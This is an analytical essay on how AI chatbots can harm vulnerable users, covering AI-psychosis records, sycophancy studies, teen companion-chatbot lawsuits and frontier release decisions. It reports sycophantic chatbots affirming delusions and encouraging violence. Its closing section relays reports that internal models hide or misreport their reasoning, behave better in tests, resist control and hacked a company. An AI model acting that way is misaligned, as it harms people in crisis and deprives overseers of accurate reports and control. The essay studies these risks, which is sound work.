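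Hospital records provide a different kind of evidence because they start with people who became ill. *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting* (Bergson, Vassall and colleagues, 2026) searched the records of 215,712 people who had received mental health care at an American medical centre. It found 28 patients (0.013%) whose notes described chatbot use that made their psychosis worse. The true number is probably higher, since a case appears only if a clinician learned about the chatbot use and recorded it.

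PsyPost describes a similar search of the records of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients in Denmark. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) reports that the search identified 38 patients for whom a chatbot may have played a harmful role. That is about 0.07%, five times the American rate, but the Danish count covers possible harm to mental health in general.

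Bergson and colleagues' figure measures something different from OpenAI's, though they think the two converge. Theirs is the share of patients whose notes record harm from a chatbot, while OpenAI's is the share of users, or of messages, with signs of illness from any cause.

Neither set of records shows how many of these patients would have become just as ill without a chatbot. Heavy chatbot use might bring on psychosis or might be an early sign of it, which researchers quoted in UCSF's *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis* call a "chicken and egg" problem. Bergson and colleagues judged that the chatbot had worsened existing symptoms in 18 of their 28 cases and triggered new symptoms in a previously healthy person in only three.

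Chatbots could plausibly make delusions worse through sycophancy, meaning that they flatter users or agree too readily. Moore and colleagues studied 391,562 messages from the chat logs of 19 people who reported psychological harm, and found sycophancy in more than 80% of the chatbots' messages. Chatbots also met users' talk of violence with encouragement about a third of the time. The researchers selected people who reported harm and had no comparison group, so the logs show how conversations can go wrong but not how often they do.

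*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) uses a formal model to argue that a sycophantic chatbot can lead even a perfectly rational user into delusion. Suppose, for example, that a user thinks a strange belief has a 10% chance of being true, and assumes each reply is twice as likely to support a true belief as a false one. Five supportive replies raise the odds from 1:9 to 32:9, or a 78% chance. If the chatbot would have agreed whether or not the belief was true, its replies were not evidence for it.

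Some studies compare chatbots with no help. Moore and colleagues cite a randomised trial in which American adults with depression, anxiety or eating disorders improved more with a therapy chatbot than people on a waiting list did. There is less evidence for ChatGPT itself. *ChatGPT Clinical Use in Mental Health Care*, a review, found only four studies that tested whether it reduced mental health problems, and in two of them it did better than the control group on some measure. People who join a treatment trial may differ greatly from those who develop delusions during months of private conversation, so gains for the first group can't be weighed against losses for the second as if they were the same people.

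### Minors and companion chatbots

*Digital Echo Chambers* (Aquilina, 2026) cites a nationwide survey of almost 11,000 people aged 13 to 17, 25% of whom had used chatbots for mental health support. Character.AI, where users talk to invented characters and imitations of celebrities, has become the main example of how this can go wrong.

In 2024 a family sued Character.ai over the death of a 14-year-old boy, alleging that one of its chatbots had drawn him into an emotionally dependent and sexually exploitative relationship and encouraged his suicidal thoughts. Other families brought similar cases. The company filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, and its chief executive blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds", according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*.

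Two days later, 40 attorneys general filed a notice with the bankruptcy court (Illinois Attorney General, *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy*, 2026). The notice, as described in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026), cites a lawsuit by Kentucky, the only state to have sued by then. According to the lawsuit, Character.AI had more than 21.6 million American accounts by March 2025, of which over 2.1 million had a declared age under 18. The states think the company probably recorded many other minors as adults because it didn't check ages properly. Their investigations found possible violations, including exposing minors to sexual and violent content and letting chatbots pose as licensed professionals. These are allegations, and the notice contains no response from the company.

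Lawsuits can establish what a company did to one child, but not whether teenagers as a group are worse off. Families sue after a tragedy, so the cases leave out lonely teenagers whom a chatbot helped. The no-AI baseline is also unclear, because a teenager without a companion chatbot might spend the time with friends, on social media or alone.

Some failures should be fixed whatever the baseline, though. If a chatbot encourages a child's suicidal thoughts, its maker should fix it even if other teenagers gain, much as American road-safety regulators can seek a recall for one dangerous fault in a car with a good overall record. Safety tests can find such faults before anyone is hurt. In October 2026 the advocacy group Common Sense Media tested ChatGPT for Teens, found that it failed in five key areas and called it an unacceptable risk (Bonifacic, 2026, *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens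 an unacceptable risk*). But a test like this can't show whether teenagers do worse with the product than without it.

Individual medical cases are hard to interpret too. Aquilina describes a 13-year-old girl whose parents took her to hospital because she had delusions and hallucinations. They had found thousands of messages between her and a chatbot from the previous three months, in which the chatbot's replies suggested that she had supernatural powers. But she also had a low fever and a week of cold symptoms and total insomnia, and her doctors investigated physical causes extensively.

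### Identity, income and language

A model may also answer differently depending on who seems to be asking. The cleanest test keeps the symptoms the same and changes one detail, such as the patient's sex, race or spelling. If the advice changes when it shouldn't, the model has a performance gap. Researchers must give the same pairs of cases to people to find out whether anyone is worse off with the model.

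One study cited by Moore and colleagues did compare models with people. Clinical psychologists reviewed replies that models and Reddit users had written to people seeking mental health support on Reddit. The models' replies were as empathetic as the users' and varied less with the poster's demographic details. On this measure, switching from peers to a model would narrow the gap between groups. The study doesn't show how a model compares with a therapist, or whether its medical advice varies as little between groups.

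The Nairobi studies also do not settle how a patient's own way of writing affects the AI's answer. AI Consult received notes typed by clinical officers, who had already put each patient's account into medical language, whereas people who consult a chatbot directly have to describe their problem themselves.

Income can matter because companies often keep their better models for paying customers. Psychiatrists gave several versions of ChatGPT 79 statements that someone with psychosis might make, along with 79 ordinary ones. All the versions often responded inappropriately to the psychotic statements, and the free version was the most likely to affirm them, according to The Washington Times (2026). The psychiatrists were concerned about poorer users, who also face a greater risk of psychosis. This gap comes from the product's price, so the company could close it by giving everyone the better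 version. The psychiatrists didn't compare ChatGPT with a friend or a doctor, so their results don't show whether a poor user would be better off with no chatbot.

Much less of this evidence covers people who speak less widely used languages. OpenAI gave one worldwide rate for each sign of distress, with no breakdown by language, and Moore and colleagues left out chat logs that weren't in English. Agweyu and colleagues warn that models learn mostly from data from rich countries' health systems and may fit poorer countries' diseases and resources badly. Their trial is mildly reassuring, since the experts rated most of the advice as safe. But Penda gave the model a summary of local clinical guidelines with every request. A Kenyan who asks an ordinary chatbot a question doesn't get that help, and may be using a language the model handles less well.

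Even a large performance gap between languages wouldn't show that these speakers are worse off using the model, because without it some would have guessed and others would have asked a local nurse. Researchers would have to measure how well guessing and asking a nurse work in each language community, where a lack of written records may make this especially difficult.

### Groups that nobody can list in advance

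Many of the people whom chatbots fail belong to a group only temporarily, which makes them harder to identify than women in a hospital or cyclists on a road. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* argues that risk builds up over days or weeks of use, as a minority of users drift towards delusions or a suicidal crisis. A user who seems well at first may therefore need protection a few days later.

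Seventeen of Bergson and colleagues' 28 patients were having their first episode of psychosis, so excluding people with a known psychotic illness would have missed them. Excluding everyone who had ever taken psychiatric medication would have covered 25 of the 28, but also huge numbers of people who use chatbots without trouble. Even a diagnosis of psychosis is a poor reason for exclusion, because another 17 patients with that diagnosis had only neutral interactions with AI, such as looking for recipes.

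Weekly rates don't show how many people are affected over a year. If the same 630,000 people showed signs of psychosis or mania every week, the yearly total would also be 630,000. If they were different people each week, it would be nearly 33 million. The true figure is between the two, but it can't be determined from OpenAI's weekly percentage.

This affects the argument from ex ante prospects. Suppose a chatbot modestly helps 200 of every 1,000 people who turn to it in distress and makes ten seriously worse. If nobody can identify the ten beforehand, each person starts with a 20% chance of a modest gain and a 1% chance of a serious loss, and many might reasonably accept those odds. But the conversation may reveal who is in danger. Once a user has written hundreds of messages about a growing delusion, their chance of harm is higher than 1%, and a company that could have noticed can't defend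 itself by citing the original odds. Because the company can't identify such users when they sign up, selective deployment for this group means changing what the chatbot does partway through a conversation.

Age is a more stable category, but online services often know only the age a user declares. A rule that protects under-18s will miss every child who enters an adult's date of birth.

### Where human help is scarce

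Defenders of general-purpose models reply that the people most at risk from a bad answer often have the least access to a good one. Agweyu and colleagues report that sub-Saharan Africa has about 0.3 doctors per 1,000 people, while the mostly rich countries of the OECD average 3.9. AI Consult's model cost about four cents a patient, less than the 15 cents saved on antibiotics. Such a tool may help more elsewhere than it did in the trial, because Penda already had regular audits and high standards, which left less to improve.

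An average can conceal cases like the one Michigan Public (2026) describes. A clinical officer in Nairobi heard a whooshing sound in a baby's chest, a possible sign of a heart defect. She credits AI Consult with helping her catch a problem she would otherwise have missed, in which case the child might have gone home untreated. A specialist confirmed the diagnosis.

That case supports giving models to health workers more than it supports leaving patients alone with a chatbot. The officer had a stethoscope, knew how to use it, and could refer the child to a specialist. A parent describing the baby's symptoms to a chatbot would not have known about the sound. Agweyu and colleagues also cite an estimate that, in low- and middle-income countries, 60% of deaths from treatable conditions occur among people who had already reached a health service. The problem for these people was poor care. An assistant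 like Penda's might improve that care, although the trial did not show that it did.

In mental health, the trial that used a waiting list as its comparison is the best support for the defenders' reply, because many people would otherwise be waiting. But it doesn't show that every chatbot is better than nothing. Someone who is becoming delusional may be safer with no reply than with one that confirms the delusion, and if they can't afford a therapist, they may well be using a chatbot's free version. A chatbot can also take the place of help that exists. The woman in NPR's report already had a therapist she could have told.

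Trials could test the reply more directly by offering an ordinary chatbot to some people on waiting lists and not to others. They would have to record who got worse as well as the average change, and include people at risk of psychosis under close supervision. They would also have to be large, since Agweyu and colleagues report that detecting modest differences in deaths or hospital admissions among primary care patients would take more than 100,000 people.

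## Deciding whether to release a frontier model

AI companies release models after quicker tests, without waiting for trials of that size. In April 2025, such tests led OpenAI to release an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, that it withdrew within days.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company came to release a sycophantic model update. The update did well on the company's standard tests and in an A/B test, where the small share of users who tried it seemed to like it. But some of the expert testers who try each model by hand thought its behaviour felt slightly off. None of the tests required for launch measured sycophancy. OpenAI gave the good test results more weight than a few testers' impressions and released the update.

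The update reached all users by Friday 25 April. It made ChatGPT validate people's doubts, fuel their anger and urge them to act on impulse. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* repeats an example from Bloomberg, in which someone pretending to have an eating disorder asked for affirmations celebrating hunger and dizziness, and ChatGPT wrote them. OpenAI could see the problem by Sunday, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

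A new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings contributed to the model's sycophancy. OpenAI thinks that this and other changes, each of which had looked useful alone, together weakened the signal that had limited sycophancy.

A bigger A/B test might not have caught this. Suppose 100,000 people try an update, 60% approve of it, and 150 of the 100,000 are in crisis. If all 150 disliked it, approval would fall only to 59.9%. Someone with a growing delusion may also like a chatbot that agrees with them, in which case the test would count the harm as a benefit. In a shorter statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction, which is a better measure but takes longer to collect.

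After the rollback, OpenAI said it would test for sycophancy before launches, give hand testing more weight, and let problems such as deception or a bad personality block a release even when A/B results looked good. For some launches it planned to invite volunteers to try the model first, though volunteers may have little in common with people in crisis. OpenAI's account doesn't establish that the update injured anyone, but it does show that a company can favour good average results over a warning from its own staff.

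### Harm to outsiders and harm to users

At the time, the safety tests that could block an OpenAI release dealt mostly with malicious users. OpenAI also checked answers about suicide and health, and tested whether its most capable models could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. Google's Frontier Safety Framework, updated in September 2025, also bases its thresholds on severe harms of this kind. Most victims of such an attack would be people who may never have used the model.

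Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), published in September for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, covers both kinds of harm. Anthropic judged that the underlying model had passed its first threshold for chemical and biological weapons because it could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known weapon. Anthropic also judged, with some uncertainty, that the model had not passed the second threshold because it could not replace the rare experts needed to develop a new weapon. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 with safeguards that block risky biology requests.

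The tests of harm to users gave these results:

| Test | Through the API, without added instructions | On claude.ai |
|---|---|---|
| Single messages suggesting a risk of suicide or self-harm: harmless replies | 99.3% | 100% |
| Long conversations about suicide and self-harm: appropriate throughout | 60% | 94% |
| Long conversations testing child safety: appropriate throughout | 84% | 100% |

Other companies build products on Anthropic's models through the API. On claude.ai, Anthropic's own service, the model also receives a system prompt, a set of standing instructions about how to behave. Another Claude model played the user in the tests, which left out some protections that apply in real use, so the scores don't measure how often harm occurs in practice. The margins of error are also wide, at 14 points for the 60% figure and seven for the 94% figure.

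Even so, the difference between the two settings is much larger than the difference between models. Mythos 5, the previous version, scored 54% through the API, a difference within the margin of error. How well the model treats someone in crisis may therefore depend on whether they reach it through claude.ai or through another company's app that lacks claude.ai's instructions. Anthropic encourages those companies to add comparable safeguards.

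Anthropic's reviewers also found that the model sometimes implied that self-harm works as a way of coping, in replies that otherwise discouraged it. The company partly fixed this by changing the system prompt, and released the model. It had dealt with a similar problem the same way in June, when it reported that Fable 5 and Mythos 5 had got worse in some respects at handling conversations about suicide.

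A biological weapon could kill enormous numbers of people at once, which is a reason to treat the two kinds of harm differently. But the harm from bad replies to people in crisis can also add up across millions of conversations. Anthropic sets no pass mark for these scores.

The results are also sorted mainly by topic, not by type of user. For example, Anthropic tested harmful requests in seven languages but gives only one overall score, 94.7% through the API, although it says elsewhere in the card that the quality of the model's output varies by language. One test does concern demographic groups. It uses questions such as which of two people, aged 78 and 22, was forgetful, and checks whether wrong answers follow stereotypes. The model showed almost no such bias. But the test measures bias in answers about older people, and a model could pass it while giving older users worse advice.

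### Marginal risk

Developers often judge a danger by its marginal risk, which is the harm a release adds to what would have happened anyway:

marginal risk = expected harm with the release − expected harm without it

Anthropic's card contains several arguments of this form. Outside testers spent about 74 hours trying to make Fable 5.1 produce working cyberattacks. They succeeded in four sessions, but only by having a weaker model assemble or complete the attack. Anthropic expects weaker models to do about as well without Fable's help, which would mean Fable added little. In long conversations, Fable also sometimes gave details of how abusers groom children. The same details appear in literature written to protect children, so Anthropic doesn't think they would meaningfully help an abuser.

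The baseline for this decision is what would happen without the release, just as the baseline for a car or a medical tool is human performance. It causes the same problems, including that an average can hide who gains. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes a biology exercise from the system card for the November models. Graders estimated that reproducing participants' work without Mythos 5.2 would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for an earlier model. An average saving of 15 days could mean that every participant saved about 15 days, or that experts saved almost none and beginners did work they could never have done alone. The second would be more alarming, because there are many more beginners.

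The baseline can also rise with each release. If each model raises the risk by 5% over the previous one, every increase looks small, but ten releases raise it by 63%. Comparing each model with a fixed baseline, such as a world without AI assistance, would show the total increase. Mowshowitz agrees that the new model falls short of the second weapons threshold, but worries about this kind of gradual increase and wants Anthropic to state in advance which result would cross the threshold.

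Marginal risk, like the RAND figures, is a total. Even a perfect estimate of it would be the same whether the added harms were spread across all users or concentrated among people with psychosis.

### European and Californian rules

Companies can voluntarily sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, to show that they meet their binding duties under the AI Act. Its safety chapter requires developers of the most capable models to assess "systemic" risks and decide in advance how much risk is acceptable. The code names four such risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control over the model; and harmful manipulation. Developers must also consider other large-scale risks, including those to public health. A company could count harm to people in crisis among these, but the code sets no limit on how much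 worse off any one group of users may be.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework, report on each new frontier model when they release it, and tell the state about critical safety incidents. The Act defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model helping with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control.

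If 500 people are seriously harmed in 500 separate conversations, the Californian definition doesn't cover them because the harm didn't come from a single incident, even though there are ten times as many victims as the definition requires. A different Californian law, also passed in 2025, comes closer to covering these cases by requiring companion chatbots to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. Neither that law nor the frontier Act requires a developer to show that people in crisis are better off with the model than without it.

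### One release, four verdicts

Suppose a company has a new model that 100 million people would use. Compared with what they use now, it would prevent 50,000 serious errors a year, such as dangerous medical mistakes. But 200,000 of the users are in crisis, and the model would add a net 500 serious harms a year among them. That would raise the yearly risk for a person in crisis by one in 400, while everyone else's would fall by about one in 2,000.

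The company could also install a detector that sends users who seem to be in crisis to the previous model. Suppose it catches 80% of people in crisis and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else.

| Option | Errors prevented | Harms added | Extra risk for a person in crisis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the previous model | 0 | 0 | None |
| Release to everyone | 50,000 | 500 | 1 in 400 |
| Release with the detector | 49,500 | 100 | 1 in 2,000 |

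Someone who counts only total harm would release the model. If an error and a harm are equally bad, they would release it without the detector, because the detector prevents 400 harms but allows 500 errors that the model would otherwise have prevented. The detector becomes worthwhile once a harm is more than 1.25 times as bad as an error. Keeping the previous model is the best of the three options only if a harm is more than 495 times as bad. The decision therefore depends most on severity, and it could change if the harms were suicides and most of the errors caused a few days of illness.

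A defender of the no-worse-off rule would reject both kinds of release, since people in crisis are worse off even with the detector. That could change if a counsellor promptly called the people it flags and this prevented at least 100 other harms, leaving the group no worse off. The verdict also depends on whether anyone can tell who is at risk. If every user were equally likely to fall into crisis, each would face a one in 200,000 chance of harm from the full release and a one in 2,000 chance of avoiding an error. An ex ante contractualist could accept those odds until a conversation revealed who was in danger.

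Two ways of prioritising the worst-served group can give different answers. Under maximin, the company should keep the previous model if people in crisis already face the highest risk. But the prevented errors might be concentrated in another group. If they were all among a million people without a doctor, whose yearly risk dropped from 6% to 1%, while the risk for people in crisis rose from 1% to 1.25%, the highest risk would fall from 6% to 1.25% and maximin would favour release. Under the Priority View, the company should release the model with the detector if harms to people in crisis count for somewhat more than other people's errors. It should keep the previous model only if those harms count for hundreds of times more.

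Selective deployment relies on the detector, so whether it is worthwhile depends on the detector's accuracy. If a harm is twice as bad as an error, the detector does more good than harm as long as it wrongly flags no more than 1.6% of other users. The company also has to consider the effect on the people the detector flags. Of about 1.16 million, only 14% would be in crisis, and the rest would get an older model unnecessarily.

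### Sorting users

Companies already give different users different versions of a model. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the two November releases share the same underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards in cybersecurity and biology. Organisations doing beneficial work in those fields can apply to use Mythos.

Sorting requests by topic can give legitimate users worse service. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) explained in June that Fable 5 would pass questions on some topics to an older model. This happened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, but sometimes affected harmless requests. Constantin's *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reported that Anthropic cut the blocks in biology by about 85% in August. Until then, some biologists got worse service than other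 customers, though not necessarily worse than they had before Fable 5, because the older model had been Anthropic's best on general release.

These tiers sort people by the danger they might pose to others. Protecting people in crisis requires sorting them by how dangerous the model is to them, which is harder because people don't apply to be classified as vulnerable. But handing a conversation to another model could work for both purposes, provided the other model handles crises better.

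Age checks are the most familiar way to protect vulnerable users. Anthropic limits claude.ai to adults and requires companies that offer its models to minors to add safeguards. Even checks that don't rely on a declared age make mistakes. Suppose software that estimates age catches 90% of minors but wrongly flags 5% of adults. If 100 of every 1,000 people who sign up are under 18, it would stop 90 minors and 45 adults, and miss ten minors. The wrongly flagged adults could show identity documents, but some have none and others won't want to link their name to private conversations. Age checks don't help adults in crisis, and a ban may leave some teenagers worse off by denying them a useful service.

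### Acne prescriptions in Utah

Another approach is staged release, in which a system is opened to more users or uses as evidence comes in. In October 2026 Utah began a pilot in which an AI from the company Nolla Health writes first prescriptions for acne. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) describes three stages. A doctor approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews the AI's decisions after they are made up to the 500th patient, and then checks a weekly sample. The AI can choose only from a short list of skin treatments, which limits the harm a mistake can do.

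Utah's contract with the company, the Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), lasts 12 months and is not an endorsement of the technology. The company may not use its terms of service to avoid liability for physical, medical or legal harm the AI causes. This gives injured patients some protection and the company a reason to find faults early.

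Release stages based on the total number of patients can still miss failures in a small group. Suppose 2% of patients have very dark skin and the AI chooses the wrong treatment for a fifth of them. The first 100 patients would include about two of them, and there is a 64% chance that the AI would get both right. The first 500 would include about ten, with an 11% chance of no mistakes. Even a doctor who saw one or two mistakes might not recognise a pattern.

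An agreement target has the same weakness. In another Utah pilot, in which a company called Legion uses AI to renew prescriptions, Utah Department of Commerce requires the AI to agree with doctors on more than 98% of the first 250 requests and more than 99% of the next 1,000. The second target allows nine disagreements. If all nine involved the same group of 20 patients, the AI would disagree with doctors about 45% of that group and still pass. (Legion's pilot also uses selective deployment, since the AI must hand over patients who show signs of suicidal thinking or mania, are pregnant, or ask for a person.)

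A state could fix this by counting patients within each group. Every prescription for a dark-skinned patient would still need a doctor's approval until 100 dark-skinned patients had been treated. Reaching 100 would take longer for small groups, but patients in larger groups wouldn't have to wait.

Critics object to any relaxing of oversight. In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board raised concerns about an earlier pilot run by Doctronic, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). In May, the campaign group Public Citizen warned in its *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026) that human review in such pilots becomes "episodic rather than continuous". How much this matters depends on how quickly occasional checks would catch a new fault.

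Staged release is harder for a general-purpose model because serious harms are rare among its users as a whole. In the hypothetical release, a test on 100,000 people would include about 200 in crisis and add an average of half a serious harm a year. A test on a million would add only five. The developer would have to get expert reviewers to judge conversations with people in crisis instead of waiting for injuries to show up in the totals.

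### Where cars and medicine are poor guides

Utah can end its pilot, and Waymo can change its cars' software. OpenAI could restore the old GPT-4o because the model ran on computers it controlled. Anthropic had similar control over Fable 5, which returned to service in July 2026 after a security failure prompted US export controls. Poireault (2026) reported in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* that a new filter blocked the technique behind the failure in over 99% of cases.

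A developer that publishes a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, gives up this control. Anyone can copy an open-weight model and remove its safeguards, and the developer can't make them delete it. If the invented release's 500 harms were spread evenly over a year and the company stopped it after four weeks, about 38 people would be harmed. With open weights, the harm could continue for as long as people used the old copies. RAND's argument for releasing driverless cars early relied on the cars improving in use, so it applies poorly to copies that nobody has to update. Selective release also fails, because a user can remove the detector.

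An AI system's faults can also spread further and faster than a person's. A careless doctor harms only their own patients, and other doctors make different mistakes, but OpenAI's update reached all of ChatGPT's users in about two days. Driverless cars are in between, since one software fault can affect thousands of them, as in Waymo's school bus recall. A company can send a repair to everyone just as quickly, but only after someone has noticed the fault.

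Companies also argue that if they hold a model back, a competitor will release one like it. Suppose 80% of users in the example would switch to a rival's equally good and equally flawed model. Withholding would then prevent only 100 harms and give up only 10,000 prevented errors. The ratio is still 100 to one, so the decision matters less but stays the same. The argument is stronger if the rival's model is worse for people in crisis. If that model added twice as many harms per person, the 160,000 people in crisis who switched to it would suffer 800 extra harms, compared with 500 from the original release. Any company can claim that its rival's model is worse, so it needs evidence.

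The hardest difference is that a hospital can avoid a diagnostic tool's errors by leaving it switched off, while an AI company may keep using an unreleased model for its own work, where the model may be dangerous. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, published by Axios in November, Mills (2026) reported that many employees of the two companies no longer believe their most powerful internal models can be safely released. More than two dozen sources described models that had been difficult, if not impossible, to control in internal tests. Staff were debating whether to limit future frontier models to internal use, and some people thought the companies should stop training new ones.

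OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might slow down or hold back, even to its own disadvantage. Anthropic had already argued in its August *Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic harm from some kinds of misaligned behaviour, in which a model pursues aims its developer didn't intend, was less likely to come from customers' use of its models than from its own.

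The Axios report rests largely on anonymous sources, who fear losing control of models rather than failing one group of users. But they also said that the most advanced models sometimes hide their reasoning or give a misleading account of it, which matters for both problems. A developer can't rely on a figure such as 500 added harms if the model behaves better in tests than with users. Internal use also divides the benefits and risks unevenly, because the company gets the model's help while outsiders bear much of the risk if it escapes control, as they did when unreleased models hacked the AI company Hugging Face.
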